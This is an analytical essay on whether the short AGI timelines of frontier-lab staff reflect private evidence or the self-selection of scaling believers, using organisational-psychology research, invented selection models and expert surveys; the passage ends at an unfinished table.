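# Self-selection of scaling believers into AI laboratories, and what it does to their forecasts

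## Why it matters who makes an insider forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades. Some of the earliest dates come from the leaders and many of the staff of the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models (usually OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI). These people are trying to build AGI and tend to expect it within a few years, while broad panels of experts from universities, industry and policy institutes tend to expect it in a few decades. Such a forecast is called a timeline, and it is usually the year by which a person gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The insider gap is the difference between the typical timeline of lab staff and that of comparable experts outside the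 labs.

### The gap in one pair of figures

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) converts to 2028 or 2029. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity unaided, as Einstein did in 1915.

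The outside figure comes from a survey conducted in April and May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, the year 2050.

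That condition makes the outsiders' timeline look slightly shorter than it is. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's forecast gives a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century is included, an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% in the conditional forecast. If the panel's figures are treated as one person's forecast, that point falls in the later 2050s. The gap is therefore about two decades using the published date and closer to three using the adjusted one.

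The two questions differ. The institute's version requires a product on sale, a ceiling on cost, and agreement from a majority of experts, none of which Hassabis mentions. But Hassabis requires more ability. In January 2026 remarks reproduced in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he asked for the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as physical skill. The difference in wording alone seems unlikely to explain a twenty-year gap.

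In those January remarks Hassabis also put AGI five to ten years away. By the end of spring he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year, and by October he was saying two to three years. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the large labs' methods, compares the first two forecasts and agrees with the longer one. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. Selection can explain why someone with short timelines runs the lab, but not why the same person shortened them between January and October.

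Other lab leaders made their forecasts earlier. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes both in its summary of the panel's first three survey rounds, and reports that the panel's median expert expected much less.

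The evidence on ordinary staff is thinner. In those same rounds, the institute found no systematic difference between people in industry and the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between expert groups, 32 (7.8%) reached statistical significance, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. This counts against the idea that anyone who earns a salary from AI has short timelines. It is weaker evidence about the frontier labs, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading companies, which included the chip maker Nvidia. The survey could easily have missed a difference found only at the labs.

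### The scaling view

Many of the short timelines rest on the idea that AGI will emerge given enough computing power and data, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* summarized it in 2024. A scaling believer is someone who expects broadly current methods to lead to AGI with more computing power, data and training.

When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed academics, over three-quarters of the respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (Fortune, 2025). Inside the labs, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that scaling up large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) would not produce human-level AI. A person can also expect human-level AI soon without believing that scaling alone will produce it. In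 April 2026 Hassabis listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve, and he continued to shorten his forecast.

### Four ways to get the same gap

Lab staff may know more than outsiders. They see results from unreleased models, internal tests, and experiments that nobody publishes because they failed. Such information is private evidence, meaning outsiders do not yet have it.

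The labs may instead have filled up with people who already expected AGI soon. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years off has little reason to join a company whose stated purpose is to build it, and the company has little reason to prefer that candidate. An employee who stops expecting it soon has a reason to leave. The result would be a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population that comes from who joins and stays, regardless of what members learn there.

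Lab leaders also have a financial incentive to predict that AGI will arrive soon. A forecast of AGI in three years makes a better case for an enormous investment than a forecast of AGI in thirty, and Fortune observes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. The incentive may affect only what leaders say in public, or it may also affect what they believe, since people are good at persuading themselves of convenient things.

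The last cause is the influence of colleagues. A recruit who arrives with a timeline of 2045 and eats lunch every day with people who say 2029 will probably drift towards 2029, even if none of them has presented any data.

Each of these is a confound for the others, because it could produce the same observed difference and so hide how much they contribute. All four probably operate at once. The main problem, here and in the cases that follow, is to tell private evidence from selection, because private evidence gives outsiders a reason to move towards the insiders' forecast and selection does not. Suppose that one capable researcher in ten expects AGI within five years, and that a lab hires only from that tenth. Its staff will all expect AGI within five years, and they would do so even if AGI were a century away. An outsider who collected a thousand forecasts from this lab would learn only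 that a minority of the field holds the view, which the outsider could have learned without asking the lab.

### Should outsiders defer?

In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, takes AI company leaders' forecasts seriously even though the leaders are "obviously selected to be bullish" and want to hype their work and raise funds. He argues that they have the clearest view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. He guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, though maybe only by a few years.

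Todd also sees problems with the other groups of forecasters. Surveys of published AI researchers reduce the selection effect, but being good at research doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and the respondents gave inconsistent answers. The users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, seem to be unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting political events, know less about the technology. If Todd is right, there is no unselected panel to use as a neutral comparison, and the insider gap is a difference between groups that are each selected in their own way.

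Todd does not try to say how much the insiders' better view is worth. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, do try, in an essay of December 2024, and their answer is: very little. Several companies work close to the state of the art, and some of them publish their models and methods. The informational advantage of any one lab is therefore a few months at most, which is minor in a forecast that looks three years ahead. They add that insiders had long hinted at alarming things they could not disclose, yet when whistleblowers did come forward, they turned out to be relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. (The essay makes an exception for what the whistleblowers revealed about OpenAI's internal safety processes.)

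The essay also treats technical expertise as a weak reason to defer to insiders. It argues that academia has as much of this expertise, and that AI forecasts don't need much of it because they rely on crude extrapolation of trends. In its view, business and social factors matter at least as much, and engineers tend to neglect them and grow overconfident, as they did during a decade of overoptimism about self-driving cars. The essay sees a strong reason to discount insiders' forecasts in their commercial interest in what they predict and their record of making predictions that serve it. It also describes insiders as living in a bubble and consuming the hype they sell, which amounts to saying that their colleagues influence them.

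The argument about a few months is the most useful of these because it quantifies insiders' private evidence. But it conflates how early insiders see a result with how much the result should change their forecasts. Someone who watches a new training method succeed half a year before publication might reasonably shorten their timeline by several years. Still, any single advantage is temporary, because outsiders can examine the product once it is on sale. If the gap between insider and outsider forecasts stays wide for years, there must be either a steady supply of new secrets or some other cause.

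The news that prompted the essay is awkward for its thesis. Reports had just revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and Narayanan and colleagues see no reason to doubt that many labs had completed larger training runs without releasing the results. Outsiders would have liked to have this private evidence. It pointed towards slower progress, and while the labs withheld it, their leaders kept assuring everyone that scaling would continue. Insiders may therefore know more than outsiders and still be poor guides, if they share good news and withhold bad news.

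The charge of commercial interest also has a weakness, which is that it could fit whatever a forecaster says. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, talked up scaling while OpenAI needed money, and talked about running out of training data once he led a smaller start-up with less money to spend on computing. The essay suggests that interest may explain both, but the ordinary explanation, that he had seen larger training runs disappoint, fits too.

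### Secret reasons

Outsiders cannot inspect private evidence. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, began a 2019 essay with this problem. She described an organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI closer. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor also argued that funding rewards predictions that a breakthrough is near. The Human Brain Project, whose founder promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years, later received over a billion euros from the European Union. She alleged motivated reasoning on a large scale, without accusing most people of conscious lying. She allowed that some researchers might really have private information, but thought this unlikely.

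The best reply in the comments made an equally good case for a bias toward long timelines. Many researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after the field had promised too much, and feared that another burst bubble would hurt its credibility. To them, long timelines sound sober and scientific, while short ones sound like hype. A researcher who says that AGI is far off but narrower AI will be very useful gets most of the benefits of optimism without the embarrassment. Taylor conceded that this pressure exists and said that one could model it along with the others. Neither side measured anything, so the exchange doesn't settle the net direction of the bias, but it does show that readers can't assume outsiders' forecasts are free of motives.

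Other commenters defended secrecy. Physicists who thought in the 1930s that an atomic bomb was possible had good reason not to publish the argument, but they could have published the conclusion. One commenter proposed a similar compromise for AI, in which forecasters state the probability openly and say how much of it rests on reasons that must stay private. Lab leaders seldom do this. Outsiders who have to guess at the private reasons can also overestimate them. Another commenter recalled that the public case for the American Space Shuttle did not make sense, so the Soviet Union inferred a hidden purpose. By this account, it built a copy to be ready when the purpose became known.

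### Selected, and possibly right

Self-selection doesn't show that the short timelines are wrong. If scaling works, a lab staffed entirely by people who already believed in it will be right. Self-selection may even have brought the better judges into the labs. Six years after Taylor's essay, a commenter who had been sceptical in 2019 returned to admit that the enthusiasts, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI.

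There is reason to be wary of outsiders' forecasts too. In 2022 the published researchers in 80,000 Hours' review expected AI to manage simple Python code in about 2027; it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The spring 2026 survey may be a second example. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, the testing organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress on software tasks may be faster than progress towards AGI, so a panel can underestimate the first and still be right about the second.

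## How joining, hiring and leaving change the average forecast

If people with short timelines are more likely to apply, get an offer and stay, a lab's average timeline can fall by more than a decade without anyone there learning anything or changing their mind.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The best-known account of this process is by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider. *The People Make the Place* (Schneider, 1987) argued that the people in an organisation make it what it is, and that they got there through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition (ASA). Attraction means that people apply to organisations whose members seem to resemble them. Selection means that the organisation hires the applicants who resemble its members, whereas the term "selection effect" covers the whole cycle. Attrition means that people who turn out not to fit leave. Each round makes the staff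 more alike. According to *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004), Schneider and his colleagues expected this to harm organisations by making them ingrown and resistant to change.

The theory is about values, personalities and attitudes. A belief about when AGI will arrive isn't quite any of these, but it may work in much the same way at a company that exists to build AGI.

Although the theory is famous, there is little evidence for it. In *Do the People Make the Place?*, Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025) reviewed forty years of research. Among more than 6,000 articles that cited the theory, they found 321 studies that based their hypotheses on it. Only 77 of those, or 24%, tested any part of it, and only one published study directly tested the central claim that the cycle makes an organisation's people more alike. Contrary to the theory's prediction that this similarity is harmful, several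 studies found that more homogeneous organisations performed better.

Much of the older evidence comes from a single point in time. Billsberry describes a study by Schneider and colleagues of 12,739 managers from 142 American organisations, which found that managers' personality profiles differed between organisations. That fits the theory, but such data can't show which step produced the difference, or whether people changed after they arrived. An earlier study in Billsberry's review, of 344 managers in four British organisations, supported attraction and selection but not attrition, because senior managers fitted their organisation's profile no better than junior ones did. A study of 93 top management teams at American banks did support attrition. Executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave, but the differences were in age, education and career history,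 not outlook.

Billsberry's own test went against the theory. He compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of the companies' employees and senior managers, and of other people seeking similar work at the time. Applicants resembled others seeking the same kind of work, but once he allowed for that, they did not especially resemble the people at the company they had applied to. They seem to have chosen an occupation and then applied to whichever employer was available. If AI researchers behave like this, attraction might explain why they have shorter timelines than economists, but not why researchers at a frontier lab have shorter timelines than those at a university. Utilities are a weak test of that, though, because few people decide whether to apply to a water company based on a disputed prediction about the future.

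*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), a later study, used several waves of personality data to follow the process over time. It found that organisations became more homogeneous inside and more different from one another, to varying degrees. Hiring did most to make people within an organisation alike, while attraction did most to make organisations differ. The insider gap is a difference between organisations, so if beliefs behave like personality traits, most of it would arise before the lab reviews applications. That is a large assumption, since the pattern varied even among personality traits. Convergence inside organisations was strongest for extraversion, and divergence between them was strongest for neuroticism.

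None of this research measured forecasts. It makes selection at the labs plausible but doesn't show how strong it is. It also shows that people can become similar after they join a group. Billsberry cites a study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance. Anyone who surveyed only the final-year students could easily have concluded that the college had admitted mostly liberals.

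### Why people overrate what they choose

The ASA cycle explains why people in a lab would agree with each other, but not why they would be too optimistic. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen offers an explanation that doesn't require wishful thinking. He considers rational people with differing priors, meaning different beliefs before they see any evidence. Each picks the action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated, because overestimated actions look better.

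In a hypothetical example, a young researcher chooses among ten research programmes, each with a 50% chance of success. Her estimates of those chances are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the programme that looks best to her will appear to have about a 65% chance. She therefore joins a programme that she overrates by about 15 points, even though she reasoned correctly from her own starting point. Her new colleagues overrate it too, because they chose it in the same way.

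The argument applies to every research programme, including scaling's rivals. An academic who has spent fifteen years on a different route to machine intelligence probably overrates that route, and may underrate scaling as a result. But the argument holds only if some people overrate a programme and others underrate it. If almost everyone in the field underrated scaling, the people who chose to work on it might be those who underrated it least.

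Van den Steen derives several other biases from the same mechanism. People credit success to their own choice of action, blame failure on outside causes, and overestimate their control over the outcome. At a lab, staff would treat a strong new model as evidence for scaling but attribute a weak one to a shortage of chips, so they could keep the same timeline through many disappointments.

Van den Steen (2011), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents*, shows that people who try to update optimally give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate and too little to information whose precision they underestimate. On balance they become too sure of their conclusions, and this tends to get worse as they receive more data. Suppose two researchers see the same internal test results every week. One thinks the tests predict real-world ability closely, the other thinks they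 predict it loosely, and the second is right. After a year the first researcher will be much more confident than the second. Insiders see more data than outsiders, but their greater confidence is poor evidence that the data justify it.

In a 2010 paper, Van den Steen traced shared beliefs within firms to screening, self-sorting and joint learning. Screening and self-sorting correspond roughly to Schneider's selection and attraction. A manager who is convinced that scaling works has a practical reason to hire people who agree, since they will make the decisions the manager thinks correct, and a believer has the same reason to prefer a believing manager. Joint learning instead changes the beliefs of people already inside, because colleagues who watch the same experiments tend to draw similar lessons. A lab can therefore become unanimous through experience as well as recruitment, and we can't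 tell from the unanimity alone which caused it.

### Pay in shares

Pay can sort people by belief even if the company never asks what they believe. Oyer and Schaefer (2004) studied American firms in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price.

Oyer and Schaefer rejected the usual explanation for options, that they make people work harder, in the case of middle managers, who own too little of the company for their own effort to noticeably affect the value of their holdings. At one firm with over 10,000 employees, a typical grant gave a middle manager about one millionth of the company. For this grant to be the best way to motivate managers, each would have to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost them the equivalent of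 about two cents. If so little extra effort produced that much, the firm would surely find a simpler way to get it.

They then considered sorting by working out, for each of 216 firms, what the package of salary and options cost and what an employee would have to believe to prefer it to the same sum in cash. At three of the four firms they examined closely, an employee who expected the share price to rise by 10% a year would have taken the cash. A fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected 25% a year would have taken the package with options at 205 of the 216 firms. Applicants who differ only in what they expect of the company can therefore disagree about whether the same offer is worth more or less than its cost in cash.

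This calculation shows which beliefs would make the packages attractive, but not whether employees held them, because nobody asked them. Expecting a 25% return was also not rare at the time, as the average return on these firms' shares in 1999 was well above that. Oyer and Schaefer conclude that the data are consistent both with sorting and with firms using the packages to keep staff from leaving.

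An optimist at a listed company could take a cash salary and buy the shares, so firms can profit from employees' optimism only under certain conditions. Bergman and Jenter (2005), in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation*, name two: employees prefer the firm's own options to the traded shares, or the market already overprices the shares. They also find evidence that firms grant options broadly when employees are likely to be too optimistic about the stock. A lab whose shares are not publicly traded should attract optimists more strongly than the firms in these studies, because for most optimists a job there is the easiest way to get a stake.

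A person can expect a lab to grow rich by selling useful software and still think AGI is fifty years away. But if the lab's valuation rests partly on the hope of AGI, an applicant who doesn't share that hope will value its shares less and be harder to recruit with equity.

Share-based pay also affects who leaves. Employees usually have to stay for some years before their options vest, meaning that they can keep them. This might seem to hold doubters in place and so weaken attrition. Yet an employee who has stopped believing in the company expects less from unvested options and gives up less, by his or her own reckoning, on walking out. The handcuffs are loosest on the people who doubt the gold. (Someone who doubts AGI but expects the share price to go on rising anyway has every reason to stay.)

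### An invented field of a thousand researchers

In this invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers, each with a timeline measured in years from now. The timelines are normally distributed, with a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 10. The mean is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast of 2050, and the standard deviation is an arbitrary round number.

One lab exists, and everybody with a timeline below 15 years joins it. The average timeline of those who join is

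average = μ − σ × φ(a) / Φ(a), where a = (c − μ) / σ.

μ is the mean of the field, σ is its standard deviation and c is the cutoff. a is the number of standard deviations the cutoff lies above the mean, and is negative if the cutoff is below the mean. Φ(a) is the share of the field below the cutoff, and φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. With a cutoff of 15 years, a is −1, φ(a) is 0.242 and Φ(a) is 0.159. The ratio φ(a)/Φ(a) is 1.525, so the 159 joiners average 25 − 15.3, or about 9.7 years.

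Later, everyone at the lab with a timeline above 12 years leaves. Now a is −1.3, the ratio is 1.770, and the 97 people who remain have an average timeline of about 7.3 years. The lab's average is almost eighteen years shorter than the field's, although nobody has run an experiment or learned anything new.

The bell curve is slightly wrong here because it gives about six of the thousand researchers a timeline below zero. Excluding them would change the two averages little, to 10.3 and 8.0 years.

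The effect doesn't depend on a sharp cutoff, which is also unrealistic. Suppose each extra year on a person's timeline makes them 10% less likely to join. If timelines in the field are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the joiners' average will be kσ² years shorter than the field's, where k = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the gap is 10.5 years. Even with that gap, recruiters could truthfully say that they welcome sceptics, and the lab would employ some people with timelines of 25 or 30 years.

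In this version, the shifts from Schneider's steps add up. If each extra year in a person's forecast makes them only 4% less likely to apply, 4% less likely to get an offer and 4% less likely to stay, each step lowers the average forecast by about 4 years, and the three together lower it by about 12. Someone who examined only one step might reasonably call the bias slight.

The σ² in this expression means that the shift grows with the square of the disagreement among researchers. Researchers disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so selection can move a lab's average forecast a long way. If their timelines had a standard deviation of 2 years instead of 10, the same 10% reluctance would move the lab's average by only about five months.

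### Adding private evidence

Now suppose that people at the lab also learn things that outsiders don't know, and that this shortens their timelines by an average of s years. The observed gap between the lab and the field becomes

gap = σ × φ(a) / Φ(a) + s.

An outsider can observe the gap but neither of the terms on the right. These three invented labs all draw on the same field and all report an average timeline of 9.7 years:

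| Lab | Who joins | Years from selection | Years from private evidence | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone below 15 years | 15.3 | 0 | 15.3 |
| B | Everyone below 22 years | 10.0 | 5.3 | 15.3 |
| C | A random sample of the field | 0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |

The staff of lab A have no special knowledge, so an outsider should ignore their average forecast. An outsider who trusts the judgement of the staff at lab C should shorten his or her timeline by about fifteen years. Outsiders cannot tell the labs apart from the averages alone.

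The two terms can also interact, which makes the average even less informative. Suppose the 159 joiners receive some news before anyone decides whether to leave, and they still leave if their timeline is above 12 years. With no news, those who stay average 7.3 years. If good news takes three years off every timeline, everyone is below 12, nobody leaves, and the lab averages 6.7. If bad news adds three years to every timeline, everyone who started above 9 leaves, and the 55 who remain average 7.8. Each person's timeline is six years longer after the bad news than after the good news, but the lab's published average is only about one year longer, because the people with the longest timelines leave after the bad news. The number of departures ranges from none to 104.

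If real labs work like this, a lab's average forecast could stay stable even after something discouraging had happened there, and the people who left would hold much of the information about it.

### What the size of the lab can reveal

An outsider who knows the cutoff and the spread of opinion can still work out the field's mean forecast from the share of the field that passes. The formula is μ = c − σ × z, where μ is the mean, c is the cutoff, σ is the standard deviation, and z is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of people below it. With a cutoff of 15 years and a standard deviation of 10, a share of 16% puts z at about −1 and implies a mean of about 25 years, while a share of 50% puts z at 0 and implies a mean of 15.

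This is information only about the field's opinion, which is worth only as much as the evidence behind it and which a good survey could have found more directly. The implied mean also depends on the spread. A 16% share would imply a mean of 20 years if the standard deviation were 5 years, and a mean of 35 if it were 20. Changes over time are more useful. If the share passing the same cutoff rises from 16% to 50% in a few years while the standard deviation stays at 10 years, then the field's mean has fallen by ten years, and something must have persuaded people.

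High pay makes the lab's share of the field harder to interpret, because it attracts people who do not hold the belief. Suppose the lab doubles its salaries and now employs half the field. The 16% of the field who already believed are still there, and the other 34% come for the money. An outsider who applied the formula would conclude that the field expects AGI in 15 years, when it still expects it in 25.

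The newcomers would also bring the lab's average closer to the field's, raising it from 9.7 to about 22 years if they are a random draw from the people above the cutoff. Generous cash pay should therefore shrink the insider gap, whereas pay in shares should widen it because it selects for optimists. If a lab offers both to people who already have comfortable jobs elsewhere, the gap could shrink or widen. So if a gap persists at a lab with very high cash pay, it is a little harder to explain by attraction alone. It may also arise because the lab chooses believers from its larger pool of applicants, or because the newcomers adopt their colleagues' view.

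Private evidence can also cause people to join. A researcher may hear about an unpublished result from a friend at the lab, shorten her timeline and apply the next week. A survey of new recruits would then record her short timeline as a belief she brought with her, even though it came from inside the lab. Oyer and Schaefer allow for the same possibility with stock options, where an applicant may be optimistic because a friend at the company has told him something. They consider it an exception, since employees accept lower pay in exchange for equity before they gather most of their inside information.

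Suppose, in the invented field, that the lab shows every researcher a demonstration that shortens their timeline by ten years. Everyone who began below 25 years now falls below the cutoff of 15, so half the field joins. These recruits averaged 17 years before the demonstration and average 7 after it. They are now 18 years below the field's original mean, with 8 years of that gap due to selection and 10 to evidence, and the whole gap existed before anyone started work. Without the demonstration, the lab's average would have been 9.7 years. Real evidence that shortened every researcher's timeline by ten years therefore lowered the lab's average by less than three, while tripling the number of willing recruits.

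Forecasts that people made before they joined a laboratory are thus useful but not decisive. They can't reflect what a person learned on the job, but they may reflect information that reached the person earlier.

### Outsiders are selected too

People outside the labs are not a random sample either. Sceptics may stay in universities because of their views on scaling, just as believers leave because of theirs. The average timeline outside the labs would then be too long.

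Part of this effect is arithmetic. When the 159 researchers with the shortest timelines join the invented lab, the average timeline of the 841 left behind rises from 25 years, the average for the whole field, to 27.9. The lab's average is then about 18 years shorter than the outsiders', but only 15.3 years shorter than the whole field's. Later, 62 people leave the lab with timelines between 12 and 15 years, which are longer than the lab's average but shorter than the outsiders'. Their departure lowers the lab's average from 9.7 to 7.3 years and the outsiders' from 27.9 to 26.9, so both groups appear to expect AGI sooner, although nobody has changed their forecast.

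The size of this effect depends on what share of the field the labs have hired. If they took only the 5% of researchers with the shortest timelines, the average timeline of the rest would rise by about one year. The loss of believers can therefore explain a long average timeline outside the labs only if the labs have hired a large share of the people a survey would otherwise reach. That is more plausible for specialists in large language models than for computer scientists in general, and hardly plausible for economists.

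Universities could also attract or retain sceptics more actively, but the case for this seems weaker than for the labs. A computer science department does not exist to promote the view that AGI is far away, and a professor who expects AGI in five years can teach the same courses as one who expects it in fifty. Van den Steen's argument still applies to academics who have built their careers on other methods. Selection also affects who studies the question. People who consider AGI remote seldom spend years working out when it will come, so the arguments for short timelines may be more developed than the arguments against them for reasons unrelated to their truth. Academics partly make up for this by publishing a good deal on what current models cannot do, but few of them turn it into a forecast date.

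Fear of sounding strange can also lead outsiders to state longer timelines than they believe. This widens the measured gap just as selection does, but it isn't a selection effect, because it would distort the answers of even a representative group. The pressure probably runs the other way inside a lab, where a late date such as 2060 sounds strange. If outsiders in the invented field overstated their timelines by three years and insiders understated theirs by one, a gap of 18 years would become one of 22. The extra four years would not reflect any difference in belief, and three of them would come from the outsiders, whose answers are usually treated as the neutral standard.

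## Surveys that compare AGI researchers with other experts

Before the frontier labs existed, the closest equivalent to their staff was researchers who worked directly on general intelligence, while most of the field worked on narrower problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, kept a collection of public predictions about human-level AI. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, analysed the collection in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* and found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People who worked in neither field gave dates several decades later than the AI researchers outside AGI, and futurists gave slightly earlier dates than the AGI researchers.

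Selection would produce roughly this order if optimists tend to go into AI and the most optimistic of them go into AGI. AI Impacts therefore expects both groups to forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned as much about the subject.

The samples are tiny, though. The collection's statements since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. If the medians rest on about this many statements, and forecasts in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 years, the difference between the medians for AGI researchers and other AI researchers would have a standard error of about nine years. A measured gap of 20 years would then be compatible with a true gap of 2 to 38 years.

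### How much of the gap could be selection?

AI Impacts argues that the effect of selection is no larger than the whole gap, which is about two decades, because other biases probably add to the gap too. Wishful thinking and the planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take) could also make AGI researchers' dates too early, and AI Impacts sees few reasons to expect an effect in the opposite direction.

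The argument is weakest on expertise, which AI Impacts admits could either lengthen or shorten timelines. People who work on AGI may discover obstacles that others overlook. If that lengthened their timelines by 5 years while selection shortened them by 25, the observed gap would be 20 years, which is less than the effect of selection. The argument therefore doesn't establish two decades as the upper limit on that effect, though it is a reasonable guess.

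AI Impacts also attributes most of the bias to the AGI researchers, because they are the smaller group. This follows if selection causes the whole gap and the combined average of the two groups is unbiased. If AGI researchers make up a share p of the field and their average forecast is G years earlier than that of the others, their average is (1 − p) × G years too early and the others' is p × G years too late. If 5% of researchers work on AGI and the gap is 20 years, the AGI researchers are 19 years too early and the others are one year too late. If 40% work on AGI, the errors are 12 and 8 years.

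The assumption about the combined average is harder to defend. AI Impacts itself believes that AI researchers as a whole are too optimistic, because they too chose their field. If so, the forecasts of AI researchers outside AGI are also too early, and the AGI researchers' error is larger than the gap between the two groups. But if the whole field was too pessimistic, the AGI researchers may have been closer to the truth than anyone else. The size of a group is not evidence for either possibility.

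AI Impacts concedes that its data don't strongly imply any bias, since expertise could explain the differences. If it does, one group had information the other lacked, and AI Impacts suggests finding out what it was. The collection also has a second selection effect, because it includes only people who chose to make a public prediction. AI researchers who thought the question was silly would usually have said nothing, and those who stayed silent may have had longer timelines than those who spoke.

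### Four groups asked the same question

A survey can reduce this problem by asking a list of people the same question, whether or not they had planned to speak. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Later surveys use the same term for a more demanding standard.

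| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences, Oxford 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
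| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |

The AGI group's median date was 8 to 10 years earlier than the others', about half the gap in the MIRI collection. The average date was almost the same for the AGI group (2073) and the most cited authors (2072), but a few people gave extremely late dates, which pull the averages far beyond the medians. The groups disagreed more clearly about what would happen after HLMI (last column of the table).

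This gap is useful because private evidence probably explains little of it. In 2012 nobody had a secret model resembling today's systems, and the people at these conferences mostly discussed ideas they published. They also weren't scaling believers in particular. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% of all respondents chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. The groups differed significantly on only one approach, emulating a whole brain in software, which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose. The decade's difference therefore predates the evidence for scaling. It may come from selection, from the influence of colleagues, or from the AGI researchers having thought harder about the question.

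Selection also affected who responded to the survey. The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered. The median for all respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI group's. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI conferences and announced the poll there. Their letter to the most cited authors named Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put off people who thought the subject was nonsense. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

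To find out whether refusals like his had distorted the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the conference participant expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its average. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents had longer timelines, though they say the sample is too small for a confident judgement. The three are also a poor sample of non-respondents because Dreyfus's views are probably more common among the 25 who still didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom left the AGI group out of the check partly because it appeared "already biased in the opposite direction".

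They also reprint an older poll that makes the difference between audiences look much larger. In 2006, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI, 123 people voted on when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. Three years later, 21 participants in an AGI conference gave a median estimate of 2045 for AI that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differ too much to calculate the gap between the two groups, but few of the 2006 voters would have shared the typical view at the AGI conference.

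### The large surveys of AI authors

Later surveys invited everybody who had recently published at leading AI conferences. That gives much larger samples and avoids recruiting people by their interest in AGI. Three teams with overlapping members have covered 2016 to 2024:

| Answers collected | Authors invited from | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
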